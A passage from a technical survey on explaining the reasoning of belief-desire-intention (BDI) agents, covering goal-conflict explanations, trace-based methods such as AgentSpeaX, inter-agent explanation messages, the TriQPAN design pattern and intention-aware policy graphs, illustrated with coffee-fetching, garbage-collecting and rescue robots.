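| Clean by mopping | 60 |
| Get fixed in the workshop | 30 |
| Get fixed by a mechanic who comes to the robot | 0 |

Picking up the dirt and going to the workshop would take 100 units, so these plans have a resource conflict. Mopping and going to the workshop would take exactly 90, but their outcomes are inconsistent, so they still have a terminal conflict. Picking up the dirt and mopping are superfluous to each other.

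Two goals conflict only if every plan for one conflicts with every plan for the other. The robot's goals of cleaning and getting fixed don't conflict, because the mechanic can come to the robot while it cleans. Each goal and subgoal has a preference value between 0 and 1. The program lists all 14 conflict-free combinations of goals and subgoals and picks the one with the highest total value, which is for the robot to mop the floor and wait for the mechanic.

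A user can ask why the robot did or didn't pursue a goal, and the program answers by filling in a sentence template for each accepted argument. If the user asks why the robot didn't go to the workshop, the program answers that this goal conflicted with mopping, cleaning and picking up the dirt, each of which the robot preferred. It adds that going to the workshop wasn't in the set of goals with the highest utility.

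This is more than a plain BDI agent could report, but part of it is misleading. The robot didn't pick up the dirt either, so preferring to do so can't have kept it out of the workshop. The remark about utility is accurate, but it only helps a user who knows the values. When the user asks why the robot pursued the goal of getting fixed, the program answers that the goal had no conflicts and belonged to the best set, but doesn't mention the defect. A good answer would have to combine this method with the reasons from the activation stage.

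### Contrasts between goals

A question about a goal can have a foil too. Jasinski, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla (2023), in *Towards Generating P-Contrastive Explanations for Goal Selection in Extended-BDI Agents*, let the user compare the status a goal reached with another status it might have reached. Jasinski's earlier thesis covers four kinds of comparison, three of them adapted from Van Bouwel and Weber:

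| What differs | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Status | Why is mopping this spot active instead of executive? |
| Goal | Why is sweeping that spot executive, but mopping this one only active? |
| Time | Why was replacing the mop not executive at time 2, when it was at time 6? |
| Goal and time | Why was the second disposal task executive at time 9, but the first only pursuable at time 3? |

The questions about time compare things that both happened, which the contrastive methods for actions don't cover.

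To explain why a goal has one status rather than a more advanced one, Van Bouwel and Weber's form of answer cites what the goal lacked to advance. This gives an answer for the rescue robot, BOB, in the case where the goal memory was empty. The goal of responding to the call was pursuable but not chosen because BOB didn't believe that it was the most valuable goal, or that it was free of conflicts.

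Jasinski's method traces the relevant conditions back to basic beliefs, which the agent doesn't derive from other beliefs. A user can often do something about a basic belief, for example by moving an object that the robot believes is blocking its path. The method then looks for small sets of conditions that together account for everything in the question, following Grice's advice to say enough but no more. It doesn't choose between these sets or put them into words.

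If an agent has no preferences, Jasinski instructs the developer to declare that it preferred the goals it selected to the ones it didn't, even if it selects goals at random. This could make explanations unfaithful, because the agent would explain a random choice as a preference. Winikoff's valuing rule can cause a similar problem when the interpreter takes the first usable plan.

### Several intentions at once

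Conflicts between goals can also arise after the agent has started to act. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that brakes hard when another vehicle suddenly cuts in as it is moving into the lane on its left. A good explanation for the braking would be that the car had intended to change lanes and stay safe, and had believed it could do both, but put safety first and stopped when it detected the other vehicle. "To avoid a collision" would be true, but it leaves out the lane change and why the car gave it up.

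Montese knows of no method that answers questions about how an agent reasons with several intentions. The cleaning robot's program comes fairly close, since it explains which goals the robot gave up and what they conflicted with. But it resolves the conflicts before the robot acts, while the car's two intentions became incompatible after it had started acting. Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and colleagues set out a life cycle that allows for this, because a goal can return to an earlier status when it becomes incompatible with another or the agent no longer prefers it. The agent can also cancel a goal, for instance one that has become impossible or has used up its allotted number of cycles. However, the rescue robot's explanations cover neither case, so the method can't yet explain why an agent stops pursuing a goal halfway, which is the most visible way of dropping one.

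Montese's own work infers intentions from observed behaviour, which can make it hard to separate an agent's reasons from its opportunities. A car that seems very likely to change lanes may have a strong reason to do so, or may simply have an empty lane beside it. An explicit record of stages avoids this problem because, in the four-stage model, how much the agent values a goal matters at deliberation, while whether it can achieve the goal matters at evaluation and checking. Montese also plans to represent intentions that help each other, such as going to the shop both for coffee and to meet a colleague. The three forms of conflict do not cover that relationship.

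### What the extra stages cost

Someone has to write the knowledge used in these explanations. The rescue robot's programmer wrote nine rules for its three possible goals: four about beliefs, three for activation and two for evaluation. The rules for deliberation and checking come with the model. *ArgAgent* (Jasinski, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla) describes a simulator that runs such agents and displays the arguments behind each change of status. Before a run, the user must supply beliefs, rules and plans, mark every rule as strict or defeasible, and rank all the goals by preference.

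Small modelling choices can determine the outcome. If the programmer had marked the rule about open fractures as defeasible, BOB would have had no clear reason to choose the hospital over the shelter. A fixed ranking also can't represent preferences that change with circumstances, like those of the care robot that served pizza first and a frozen meal next. Jasinski's contrastive method lets preferences vary from one reasoning cycle to the next.

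The extra work also doesn't guarantee a deeper explanation. BOB's belief that taking the man to hospital was its most valuable goal is just an entry in its list of beliefs, so BOB can't answer if the supervisor asks why that goal was the most valuable. This is probably what someone would most want to know about the unanswered call for help.

These four stages, in this order, also may not be the right ones to model. Paglieri and Castelfranchi list the order as an open question, along with whether the stages run in parallel and whether every stage needs beliefs. They suggest that planning may sometimes come before deliberation. In ArgAgent, deliberation includes identifying the plans for each goal. The cleaning robot needs those plans to deliberate because it can't tell whether two goals will drain its battery until it knows how it would achieve them.

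The evidence for these methods comes from worked examples, formal proofs and a simulator. Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and colleagues prove that arguments support every change in a goal's status and that the agent keeps a record of them. They call the simulator's explanations very understandable, but they report no test with people, and neither do the other studies of goal selection described here. The closest evidence is about explanations of actions, where Winikoff and Sidorenko found that people were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings. If the same holds for goals, a designer who doesn't have the resources to model all four stages should probably start with deliberation, the stage that uses the agent's preferences.

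## Recording a run so that people and other agents can question it

The rescue robot can explain a change in a goal's status because it stored the arguments when the change happened. Explanations of actions need a similar record, because a goal-plan tree describes the program, not a particular run. Suppose Jo's agent goes to the shop at three because Ann is out. At four, when Ann is back, someone asks why it didn't use her machine. If the explainer tests the office plan's condition against the agent's current beliefs, the condition holds, so the valuing rule produces the false explanation that the agent preferred the shop.

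Repetition causes trouble too. A programmer could replace the three coffee plans with one general plan:

```
+!getCoffee(Place) : open(Place) <- goto(Place); getCoffee(Place).
```

If the agent uses the kitchen in the morning and the shop in the afternoon, the same plan in the program covers both trips, and `Place` gets its value only during the run. A plan can also post its own goal again, so a single line of code can produce dozens of decisions. When a step fails, the code shows what the agent could try next, but not which step failed or what the agent believed at that point.

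Like Davies and Esfandiari's Ex-Plan, AgentSpeaX works from a trace of the run, but it also produces the beliefs, desires and valuings of the tree-based method. Using a trace seems to help with other kinds of agents too. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) found that people judged explanations of language-model agents more faithful when a structured report of the trace supported them.

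### What to log

Ancona, Daoui and colleagues point out in *The Secret Life of Traces* that a monitor checking whether an agent obeys its specification needs only the events in order. An explanation also needs the circumstances in which they happened. If a log shows only that an agent went to a restaurant, nobody can tell whether it was hungry or had an empty fridge.

In AgentSpeaX, Winikoff and colleagues assume a log with these entries:

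- *The agent's beliefs at each step.* The explainer uses them to work out which plans the agent could have used.
- *The plans, with their variables filled in.* These show that the agent was going to the shop, and not just to some `Place`.
- *The time at which the agent selected each plan.* The agent may select a plan long before it reaches the step someone asks about, and its beliefs may change in between.
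- *The steps it carried out, in order.* These include tests, changes of belief and subgoals as well as actions.

The explainer, a separate program, also needs the plan library and any pre- and post-conditions the programmer has supplied, all of which stay the same throughout the run. The agent sends these to the explainer, then reports its beliefs along with each action and goal as it runs. The interpreter's rules for choosing and running plans do not change.

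Jason can already save an agent's state of mind to a file at every reasoning cycle if the programmer adds one setting. Ancona and colleagues instead extended two of Jason's classes to log percepts, events, options, intentions and every selection. A programmer only has to choose these classes and doesn't need to change the agent's own code.

The sample log comes from a robot that searches a grid for garbage. At the start of the third cycle, the robot believes it is at position (0,0). It then perceives that it is at (1,0) and that there is garbage there. An explainer that used only the beliefs from the start of the cycle would miss the garbage. Clock times wouldn't distinguish these steps, because every line in the excerpt has the same time, to the second. AgentSpeaX numbers the steps instead, so "time 2" means the second step in the record.

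Failures need particular care because platforms recover from them differently. Some keep the list of plans that were usable when the agent first chose, and try another from that list. In Jason, a failure creates a new event, and the programmer can write a recovery plan for it that tries the goal again. Jason then checks all the relevant plans against the agent's current beliefs. So if Jo's agent fails to get a pod and goes to the shop, an explainer needs the beliefs from before the trip to Ann's office on the first kind of platform, but those from after the failure in Jason.

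Jason also labels each failure with its type, a readable message and the line of code that failed. These labels could improve on the 2021 method, which records only that an attempt failed. But AgentSpeaX has no factor for failed attempts, and its case study doesn't include a failure, so Winikoff and colleagues still need to demonstrate their claim that its explanations stay faithful when plans fail.

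### Dating each reason

Winikoff's tree-based definition gives each factor a time but then leaves the times out of the rules. AgentSpeaX keeps them. To explain a step, it collects the following factors from every plan that led to the step, either directly or through subgoals:

| Factor | Time attached |
|---|---|
| Desire: the goal for which the agent selected the plan | When it selected the plan |
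| Belief: the plan's context condition, which held | When it selected the plan |
| Belief: the condition of another plan for the same goal, which failed | When it selected the plan |
| Valuing: another plan was usable, but the agent preferred this one | When it selected the plan |
| Belief: the step's pre-condition, minus what earlier steps had secured | When it performed the step |

Suppose the agent selects the office plan at time 1, when it believes that Ann is in, and takes a pod at time 3. The belief about Ann belongs to time 1, even if she has left by time 3. Any belief about the pod machine that the agent needs to take the pod belongs to time 3. These dates also let the explainer answer the four o'clock question about the shop correctly, because it checks whether Ann was in when the agent chose.

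The last row of the table requires pre-conditions, which AgentSpeak programs usually lack. AgentSpeaX can recover some from the plan bodies. It treats a test such as `?haveCard` as an action with `haveCard` as its pre-condition, and adding or deleting a belief as an action with that change as its post-condition.

### The residual rule

The residual is the part of a pre-condition that earlier steps hadn't already secured. It is the trace-based version of the filter in Winikoff's tree rules. Suppose Jo's agent starts the day with its card in hand, walks to the kitchen and uses the machine:

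```
pre-condition of using the machine:  haveCard & at(kitchen)
secured by an earlier step:          at(kitchen)
residual:                            haveCard
```

The agent mentions the card but not its own location, because it had met the location condition by walking to the kitchen. If it had also fetched the card during the run, the residual would be empty and this rule would add no factor.

The algorithm also handles pre-conditions that offer alternatives. It goes through the alternatives one at a time, removes every fact that earlier steps secured, and joins whatever is left with "or". The resulting condition, together with the earlier effects, is guaranteed to satisfy the pre-condition. Winikoff and colleagues call this result sound but not necessarily minimal. For example, the algorithm would keep `staffCardAvailable` even if an earlier step had secured `ownCard`, because it compares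 only the labels.

However, the guarantee is too weak for an explanation. Suppose the kitchen machine takes either a card or coins, and the agent has fetched its card and walked to the kitchen:

```
pre-condition:  (haveCard & at(kitchen)) or (haveCoins & at(kitchen))
secured:        haveCard, at(kitchen)
left over:      nothing                  or haveCoins
```

The earlier steps have already secured the whole first alternative, so the agent has nothing to report. But the published algorithm discards an alternative once it is empty and returns what remains of the others, which here is `haveCoins`. The agent would then explain that it believed it had coins, even if it had none. This answer passes the formal test because having coins in the kitchen would be enough to use the machine. A simple fix is to return an empty residual as soon as any alternative becomes empty.

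### "Why did you pick up the garbage at time 2?"

The case study for AgentSpeaX is the garbage robot, whose plan for moving on from an empty location posts the same checking goal again. A second plan deals with any garbage it finds. The run begins like this:

```
time 1   next(slot)
time 2   pick(garb)
time 3   move_towards(1,1)
time 4   drop(garb)
```

When a user asks why the robot picked up the garbage at time 2, the explainer's output includes eight factors. In this table, three related desires share a row:

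| Output | In English |
|---|---|
| `ccond not(garbage(r1))@1` | At time 1, I believed there was no garbage where I was. |
| `desire checkslot_rec@1` | I was checking locations and moving on from empty ones. |
| `ccond garbage(r1)@2` | At time 2, I believed there was garbage where I was. |
| `ncond not(garbage(r1))@2` | I couldn't use the plan for moving on, because it requires there to be no garbage. |
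| `desire checkslot_base@2` | I was still checking locations, now with the plan for dealing with garbage. |
| `desire carry_to@2`, `take@2`, `ensure_pick_rec@2` | I wanted to carry the garbage away, which meant taking it and making sure I had picked it up. |

A person would say something like "The first place was clean, so I moved on. I found garbage at the next one and picked it up so that I could take it to the disposal point." The program instead gives the same fact twice, once as the condition that held at time 2 and once as the condition that failed. It also lists two plan labels as "desires", but by the formal rule both should be the goal `check(slots)`, at times 1 and 2.

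The answer includes the belief from time 1 because of the recursion. The plan the robot selected at time 1 posted the checking goal again, and pursuing that goal led to the pick-up at time 2. Each additional empty location would also add a belief and a desire to the answer. If the robot had passed 50 empty locations before finding any garbage, the answer would contain 106 factors instead of eight. All would be correct, but almost all would repeat that the robot had found nothing yet. A person who asked why the robot picked up the garbage instead of moving on would need only the belief that there was garbage at that location.

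### First in the file

The output contains no valuings because Jason takes the first usable plan in program order. The plan for moving on comes first. At time 1 its condition held, so the robot used it, and there was no earlier plan whose rejection needed explaining. At time 2 the robot didn't move on because that condition failed, so Jason went on to the plan for garbage.

When Winikoff and colleagues introduce their factors, they imagine a cleaning robot that says it took garbage to the bin partly because it preferred that to exploring further. Their working explainer correctly omits this reason, because the robot in the case study couldn't have kept exploring, as its plan for moving on wasn't usable.

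Program order is harder to explain when a later plan is also usable. Suppose a programmer adds a third plan for the same goal, which recharges the battery and has no condition. At time 2 the robot could have used this plan, but it comes after the plan for garbage. The rules for Jason produce neither a failed condition nor a valuing for the recharging plan, so the robot can't answer "why didn't you recharge?" It didn't recharge because the programmer put the garbage plan first, but none of the kinds of factor can express that.

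The general definition of AgentSpeaX lets a designer treat plan order as a preference. This would fill the gap, but it is accurate only if the programmer ordered the plans by preference.

### Assumptions about the program

AgentSpeaX assumes that each step appears in only one of the plans the agent has selected. Suppose Jo's agent is getting both coffee and lunch, and both plans contain `goto(shop)`. The formal rules would then make the agent give both goals as reasons for a trip it made only for lunch. To prevent this, the programmer has to give the two steps different names.

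It also assumes that the explainer may have only some of the pre- and post-conditions, and that it uses those without guessing the rest. If nobody has recorded that the kitchen machine needs a card, the explanation omits the card. If nobody has recorded that `goto(kitchen)` puts the agent in the kitchen, the residual rule can't remove `at(kitchen)`, so the explanation may be longer than necessary.

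The third assumption concerns beliefs that the agent derives from other beliefs. AgentSpeaX can explain that a room is dirty because it contains debris, as long as the agent has a direct belief about the debris. It doesn't trace rules that refer to themselves, depend on the absence of a belief, or allow several ways to reach the same conclusion. For example, AgentSpeaX can't show the reasoning when an agent concludes that an office is free because the agent has no belief that anyone is inside.

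Winikoff and colleagues argue that under these assumptions an explanation may contain extra factors or lack detail, but won't be wrong. This property, soundness, is a reasonable priority because a person can skip a superfluous reason but can't easily detect a false one. But a sound explanation can be useless if the one relevant belief is listed among a hundred others. Soundness also depends on the programmer. If they forget to rename a repeated step, or declare a post-condition that the action doesn't reliably produce, the explainer can give false reasons or omit true ones.

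A more serious gap is that AgentSpeaX doesn't yet fully cover plans triggered by a change of belief, which are common in BDI programs. For example, Jo's agent might have a plan that starts when it learns that Ann has left her office. A faithful explanation of that plan would need a log that links the change of belief to any earlier action that caused it.

In the case study, Winikoff and colleagues translated the robot's run by hand into Prolog, the logic programming language they used for the explainer. Ancona and colleagues expect this conversion to be easy to automate because the logger already collects the necessary information, but they haven't built it. The case study therefore shows that the rules can produce a correct answer from a clean record. It doesn't test them on a raw log, where a program would have to match each step to the right plan, or measure how large such a log becomes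 for an agent with thousands of beliefs.

### Questions from other programs

Other programs, as well as people, may need an agent's reasons for acting. Omicini (2020), in *Not just for humans*, argued that explanation should be a basic tool of communication between different kinds of agents, not just an extra for human users. AgentSpeaX supports this by adding two message types, AskWhy and TellWhy, to KQML, a language agents use to send each other facts, requests and questions.

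An AskWhy message contains a step, the time it happened and, optionally, a foil. When an agent sends one, it suspends the intention that needs the answer, as it does for other questions, and can carry on with its other intentions. The receiving agent's explainer computes the factors, and the agent returns them in a TellWhy message. The first agent then resumes the suspended intention. An agent can also send a TellWhy message without being asked, and the receiver then just stores the explanation.

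The asking agent receives a set of dated factors rather than a sentence. If another robot asks about the garbage, it gets entries such as `garbage(r1)` at time 2. It can check these against its own beliefs, turn them into English for a person, or use them in a further question. Winikoff and colleagues deliberately let the designer choose how the agent uses them.

The design leaves some practical problems. The time in an AskWhy message is a position in the other agent's log. A robot that sees another pick up garbage can't tell from watching that this was step 2, and the messages provide no way to find out. The reply is an empty set if the step didn't happen at the given time, but an empty set could also mean that the step happened and the rules produced no reason for it. The reply should distinguish these cases. The factors are useful only to a receiver that understands them, and `garbage(r1)`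 may mean nothing to an agent from another developer.

### Five requirements for explanation between agents

Beaumont, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Inter-Agent Explainability in BDI Agents*, ask what BDI agents need if they are to explain themselves to each other. They adapt Langley's requirements into five questions, about how agents request explanations, generate the content, store it, retrieve it and communicate the result. They propose a strategy for each:

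- *Request:* a protocol for exchanging questions and explanations as messages.
- *Generate:* automatic recording, plus a way for programmers to add entries of their own.
- *Store:* identifiers for the agent's beliefs, plans and other elements while it runs, and for the links between them.
- *Retrieve:* configurable methods for selecting content and building an explanation from it.
- *Communicate:* a uniform representation that other agents can process.

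Their simple prototype, written in the agent language ASTRA, covers generating, storing and retrieving, but not the protocol or the uniform representation. AskWhy and TellWhy could serve as the protocol. For the representation, Beaumont, Yan and Collier propose a set of ontologies (shared vocabularies that programs can reason with) in *Towards an Ontology for Uniform Representations of Agent State*.

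Their example has two self-driving cars. Car A, which runs on Jason, brakes for a pedestrian. Car B, which runs on ASTRA and hasn't seen the pedestrian, asks why. Car A's log contains these events:

| Event | Type | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Percept added | pedestrian, from the crosswalk |
| 2 | Belief added | pedestrian, from the crosswalk |
| 3 | Goal created | slow down |
| 4 | Plan selected | slow down |
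| 5 | Intention created | slow down |
| 6 | Action started | brake |

Car A works backwards from the action to the intention, the goal and finally the belief, then has to put these into terms that Car B can use. Two Jason agents could exchange details specific to Jason. If one car runs on Jason and the other on ASTRA, they can use the general BDI vocabulary of beliefs, goals and intentions. A BDI agent and one built on a language model might need broader categories, such as "what" for facts and actions and "how" for plans. Here, Car A replies that it intended to slow down because it believed there was a pedestrian at the crosswalk. If Car B has its own plan to brake for pedestrians, it can now use that plan.

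An explanation can be more useful to Car B than a bare message that Car A is braking, because Car B might have responded differently if Car A had braked because its own tyre was flat. But the exchange is still a proposal, and the vocabulary it depends on doesn't exist yet. Both cars would need the same understanding of "pedestrian" and "crosswalk", as well as of "belief". Car B's sample question also doesn't say when Car A braked, so it would be ambiguous if Car A had braked twice. AskWhy avoids that ambiguity but requires a step number that Car B wouldn't know. A workable protocol could let the asking agent describe what it saw and roughly when, and leave the other agent to find the matching step.

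Beaumont and colleagues consider having Car B first ask what kind of agent Car A is, but acknowledge that this may be impractical in the short time available while driving. They suggest that Car B instead include its own type in its question, so that Car A can choose the right level of detail in its first reply.

Even a complete log of one agent may not contain the whole reason for its behaviour. In *Exploiting the MAOP Approach for Multi Level Explainability*, Yan and colleagues point out that agents also act in a shared environment and may belong to an organisation that coordinates and regulates them. Suppose an organisation assigns the east side of a building to one cleaning robot and the west side to another. The first robot can explain that it left garbage on the west side because that side wasn't its job, but the reason for the division is in the organisation's records, which the robot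 may never have accessed.

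## How an agent's design helps or hinders explanation

A log can only hold the reasons that a designer gave the agent in the first place. Harbers and colleagues point out that two programs can behave identically and still explain themselves differently, because their goal hierarchies differ. Suppose two programmers each write a kitchen plan for Jo's agent. Both agents walk to the desk, take the staff card, walk to the kitchen and make coffee, but the programmers put the walk to the kitchen in different places:

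```
Agent A                         Agent B
getKitchenCoffee (seq)          getKitchenCoffee (seq)
|-- collectCard (seq)           |-- collectCard (seq)
|     |-- goto(desk)            |     |-- goto(desk)
|     |-- take(card)            |     |-- take(card)
|-- goto(kitchen)               |     |-- goto(kitchen)
|-- getCoffee(kitchen)          |-- getCoffee(kitchen)
```

When someone asks why an agent went to the kitchen, an explainer that cites the nearest goal above the action answers "I wanted to get coffee from the kitchen" for agent A and "I wanted to collect my card" for agent B. B's answer is absurd because B already had the card, but it is faithful because B was pursuing `collectCard` when it took that step. Winikoff's rules would add the goal of getting kitchen coffee to B's answer, but they wouldn't remove the mention of the card.

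The two agents behave alike only while nothing goes wrong. If the kitchen door is locked, the failure in B passes up to `collectCard`, and B may go back to the desk for a card it is already carrying. So an odd explanation can be an early sign of a design fault.

### Goals that mean something to the listener

Based on three small user studies, Harbers and colleagues recommend explaining an action by default with the goal and the belief directly above it in the tree. Broekens and colleagues also treat the parent goal as the most important default. The designer therefore has to make sure that the goal and belief directly above each action would make sense to a listener.

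Designing an agent to explain itself well is hardest where the agent chooses between actions. Harbers and colleagues describe a cook who takes some money and then either cycles or drives to the shop. In their goal trees, all of a goal's children must have the same type of relation to it, so the designer has to insert an extra goal, "go to the shop", above the two ways of getting there. The default explanation is then "I cycled to the shop because I wanted to go to the shop." Harbers and colleagues suggest skipping a level and citing the goal of buying ingredients. Broekens and colleagues instead advise giving the choice a meaningful subgoal.

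Skipping a level is safer because it relies on a goal the agent already has. Renaming the extra goal "get to the shop cheaply" makes the answer sound better, but the answer is true only if the agent compares costs. If the agent takes the first usable plan in the file, the new name describes a motive it doesn't have. The agent needs a recorded preference to explain why the cook cycled, because neither "go to the shop" nor "buy ingredients" explains that choice.

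Designers also have to decide whether to treat two goals as steps in a sequence or make one a subgoal of the other. In an example from Harbers and colleagues, a firefighter goes to the head officer and reports new information. If these are two steps in a sequence, an explainer has to look ahead to the next goal to find the reason for going. If going to the officer is a subgoal of reporting, the explainer finds the same reason in the parent goal. Harbers and colleagues recommend citing the next goal only for actions that the agent can do in any order within one phase of a longer sequence, such as taking out flour, milk and eggs before making batter. Broekens and colleagues add that when an action opens a new phase, the explanation should include the parent goal and the belief that made that goal possible.

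A designer can also add beliefs solely for explanation. Harbers and colleagues propose background beliefs, which the agent always holds, so they never change what it does. For example, a programmer could add `machineTakesCards` to the condition of the kitchen plan. The agent would behave as before, but it could now tell a visitor why it fetched a card. This explanation is faithful in a weak sense, because the interpreter does test the condition. But a programmer could also add `coffeeIsGoodForJo`, which would pass the test every time and appear in every explanation as if it had mattered. A reasonable safeguard is to add only beliefs whose loss should stop the plan.

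According to Broekens and colleagues, an explainer that uses only the agent's own beliefs and goals needs no extra modelling, but the quality of its answers depends on how the designer wrote the agent. Giving the explainer extra knowledge lets the designer fine-tune the answers but takes more modelling work.

### Decisions that leave a record

Good names don't help if the agent discards the facts behind its decisions. In *Explainable Agents (XAg) by Design*, Rodriguez and Thangarajah (2024) argue that programmers should build explainability into software from the start, as they do modularity and usability. They regard most earlier work on explaining agents as an add-on. Their alternative is a design pattern, a reusable solution to a recurring problem in software engineering.

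Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey (2024), in *Design Patterns for Explainable Agents (XAg)*, call the pattern TriQPAN, after the steps it requires of every decision:

- *Trigger:* an event starts the decision, for example when the goal of getting coffee becomes active.
- *Query:* the agent looks up what it needs, such as the plans it could use.
- *Process:* it selects what to do.
- *Action:* it carries out the selection, for example by attaching a plan to the goal.
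- *Notify:* it publishes an event that contains the trigger, the results of the queries, the criteria and the action.

The event from one decision can trigger the next, so that adopting a goal leads to activating it and then to choosing a plan. The pattern also requires programmers to write decisions that depend only on their trigger and queries, and that always produce the same action from the same inputs. This rules out hidden counters and unrecorded random choices. Anyone can then rerun a decision from its record and check that it produces the same action.

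Rodriguez and colleagues built the pattern into the part of the agent language SARL that handles goals, and connected it to a database of events. A programmer who uses SARL's goals and plans gets the records with little or no extra work. The database supports queries about patterns over time, such as whether the agent ever gets coffee after 3 p.m., and can keep updating the results while the agent runs. Rodriguez and Thangarajah note that stored events also let a developer reconstruct the agent's state at any moment, or insert an event and see what would have followed. This is a practical way to approach hypothetical questions such as "what would you have done if Ann had been in?"

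They tested the pattern on Jo's search for coffee. When someone asks why the agent used the kitchen plan, it answers that the kitchen had a rating of 30% and that the office and the shop each had 0%. Rodriguez and colleagues admit that this is obscure. The stored record is more informative, because it includes the formula behind each rating:

```
kitchen = quality × cost × card available = 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3
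office  = quality × cost × Ann in office  = 0.5 × 1 × 0 = 0
```

The record shows that the agent rejected the office because Ann was out, even though the coffee there is better. But it also lists the distance to the kitchen, which the formula doesn't use, so a program that translates the record into English could easily cite distance as a reason when it played no part in the choice.

The record can also be inadequate when two plans tie. If Ann were in, the office would have a rating of 0.5. The same scheme counts very good coffee as 1 and a high price as 0.5, so if the shop's formula has the same form, the shop would also have a rating of 0.5 whenever the agent had money. The recorded criterion, "highest applicability", wouldn't explain why the agent chose one over the other.

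The pattern also works for agents without goals, but with a weaker guarantee that the explanation matches the code. In another test, a search-and-rescue drone flies back to base when its battery is low. It explains this with the phrase "Recharge on LOW Battery", which the programmer wrote next to the line of code that changes the drone's destination. Nothing checks that the two match. If someone later changes the rule without updating the phrase, the drone will keep giving the old reason.

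### An explainer inside the agent or beside it

In AgentSpeaX, Winikoff and colleagues instead make the explainer a separate program. Developers can therefore add explanations to existing programs and replace the explainer without changing the agent.

The main drawback of explaining decisions without a built-in record is that the explainer has to work out parts of them again. SARL's goal engine stores the usable plans it chose from, whereas AgentSpeaX stores the agent's beliefs and tests each plan's condition against them afterwards. The plans that pass this test should match the ones the agent chose from, but they can differ when a condition depends on a belief that the agent derived by a rule the explainer can't follow. A built-in record avoids that risk because the code that makes the decision also writes the record. But it requires a rebuilt interpreter, and the programmer has to apply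 the recording pattern by hand to anything outside the standard goal engine.

Rodriguez and colleagues object that Winikoff's 2021 method existed only as prototypes outside any agent language. Winikoff and colleagues reply that the pattern-based approach treats explanation as an engineering matter and doesn't formally define what an explanation contains. Both criticisms are fair, which is a reason to combine the two approaches. SARL's answers are simple templates, and Rodriguez and colleagues plan to improve them with Winikoff's algorithms. An agent could record its own decisions with TriQPAN, and a separate program could select the relevant reasons and put them into words.

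In *Requirements-based Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff (2025) link explanations to the system's written requirements. This addresses why the designers gave the agent a particular plan, which neither a log nor a goal-plan tree can show.

### Policy graphs for agents without stated reasons

All these methods assume that the agent has explicit reasons, but many agents don't. For example, an agent that learns by trial and error to collect a reward may only have a neural network that turns situations into actions. BDI agents can have the same problem once they include learned parts. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey, found that learned intentions are mostly implicit and lack transparency.

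In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) propose explaining such agents from the outside. An observer chooses simple descriptions of the agent's situation, such as what it is holding and whether it is next to the machine. Each combination of these is a state. The observer watches the agent many times and counts how often it takes each action in each state and which state comes next. The result is a policy graph, in which the nodes are states and the links between them are the observed actions, each with a probability.

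The observer also has to guess what the agent might want. A desire here is a pair, written (*S*, *a*), where *S* is a set of states and *a* is an action that would fulfil the desire in those states. The agent's intention towards a desire, from a given state, is the probability that it will reach one of those states and then perform the action:

```
I(s) = sum, over every path from s to a state in S, of
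       P(path) × P(the agent does a at the end of the path)
```

Suppose an observer watches an unknown robot start at a desk 100 times. It has three possible states: at the desk, at the coffee machine and in a meeting. Each run ends when the robot gets coffee or enters the meeting. These are invented counts:

| State | What happened | Times |
|---|---|---|
| Desk | It set off for the kitchen and reached the machine | 40 |
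| Desk | It set off for the kitchen, but a colleague took it to the meeting | 10 |
| Desk | It went straight to the meeting | 50 |
| Machine | It pressed the button | 36 |
| Machine | It left for the meeting | 4 |

The desire being tested is to get coffee, which the robot does by pressing the button while at the machine. The calculation works backwards from that action. At the machine, the robot pressed the button 36 times out of 40, so its intention there is 0.9. From the desk, it reached the machine 40 times out of 100, so its intention at the desk is 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. In the meeting, its intention is 0. In larger graphs, where a path can loop forever, the program stops once the value it passes back becomes negligible.

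The program answers "why did you set off for the kitchen?" by checking whether the action made the robot more likely to fulfil its desire. After setting off, the robot reached the machine 80% of the time, so the expected intention is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Setting off doubled the robot's chance of getting coffee, so "to get coffee" is an acceptable answer. Going straight to the meeting reduced the chance to zero, so wanting coffee can't explain that choice.

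The person who wants the explanation also sets a commitment threshold, the lowest probability at which they are willing to say that the agent intends something. Setting it involves a trade-off, which the same counts can show. The robot made 204 visits to states: 100 to the desk, 40 to the machine and 64 to the meeting.

| Threshold | States where the robot "intends" coffee | Share of visits with an explanation | Average chance that it gets coffee |
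|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Machine | 20% | 90% |
| 0.3 | Machine, desk | 69% | 51% |

A low threshold allows more of the behaviour to be explained, but the explanations are wrong more often. In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) use the last two columns as measures of interpretability and reliability, and let the user choose the balance between them.

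### Cooks in a cramped kitchen

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents share a kitchen and must deliver onion soup. They watched trained agents for 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps and tested whether the agents wanted to put an onion in an empty pot, add onions to a pot that already had some, and serve soup. The method was somewhat sensitive to real differences between agents. In one kitchen, the graph showed that two agents had divided the work, with one cooking and the other serving. An agent that acted at random had very low scores.

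In one example, an agent holding a dish in front of a pot of finished soup seemed about to serve it, but its intention to serve was only 0.505. The graph suggested that its partner was often about to pick up a dish as well, and that the agent frequently abandoned the task and let the partner serve. Users should see the number as well as the answer, because the program would report an intention to serve soup with a threshold of 0.5 but no intention at all with a threshold of 0.51.

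The method can also fail to find any reason. In the 2024 study, one agent never reached a state where it could have fulfilled any of the desires the researchers had proposed, so they concluded that its behaviour could not be explained in those terms. Admitting this is better than inventing a motive, though the failure might only mean that nobody had guessed the right desire.

It is harder to tell an aim from a side effect, because both can have a high probability. If Jo's agent passes Ann's office every time it walks to the kitchen, an observer who tests the desire "pass Ann's office" will find a strong intention, and the program will use that intention to explain each step along the corridor. A BDI agent wouldn't make this mistake, because its goals include getting coffee but not passing the office. The graph also can't cover actions that the agent didn't take while the observer was watching.

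### Wanting and being able

Even for a genuine aim, the number combines how often the agent chooses to pursue it with how often the world lets it succeed. Compare the robot at the desk with a second robot, which always sets off for the kitchen but gets through only 40% of the time because the corridor is usually blocked. Both press the button in 90% of their visits to the machine:

```
first robot:   0.5 (sets off) × 0.8 (gets through) × 0.9 (presses) = 0.36
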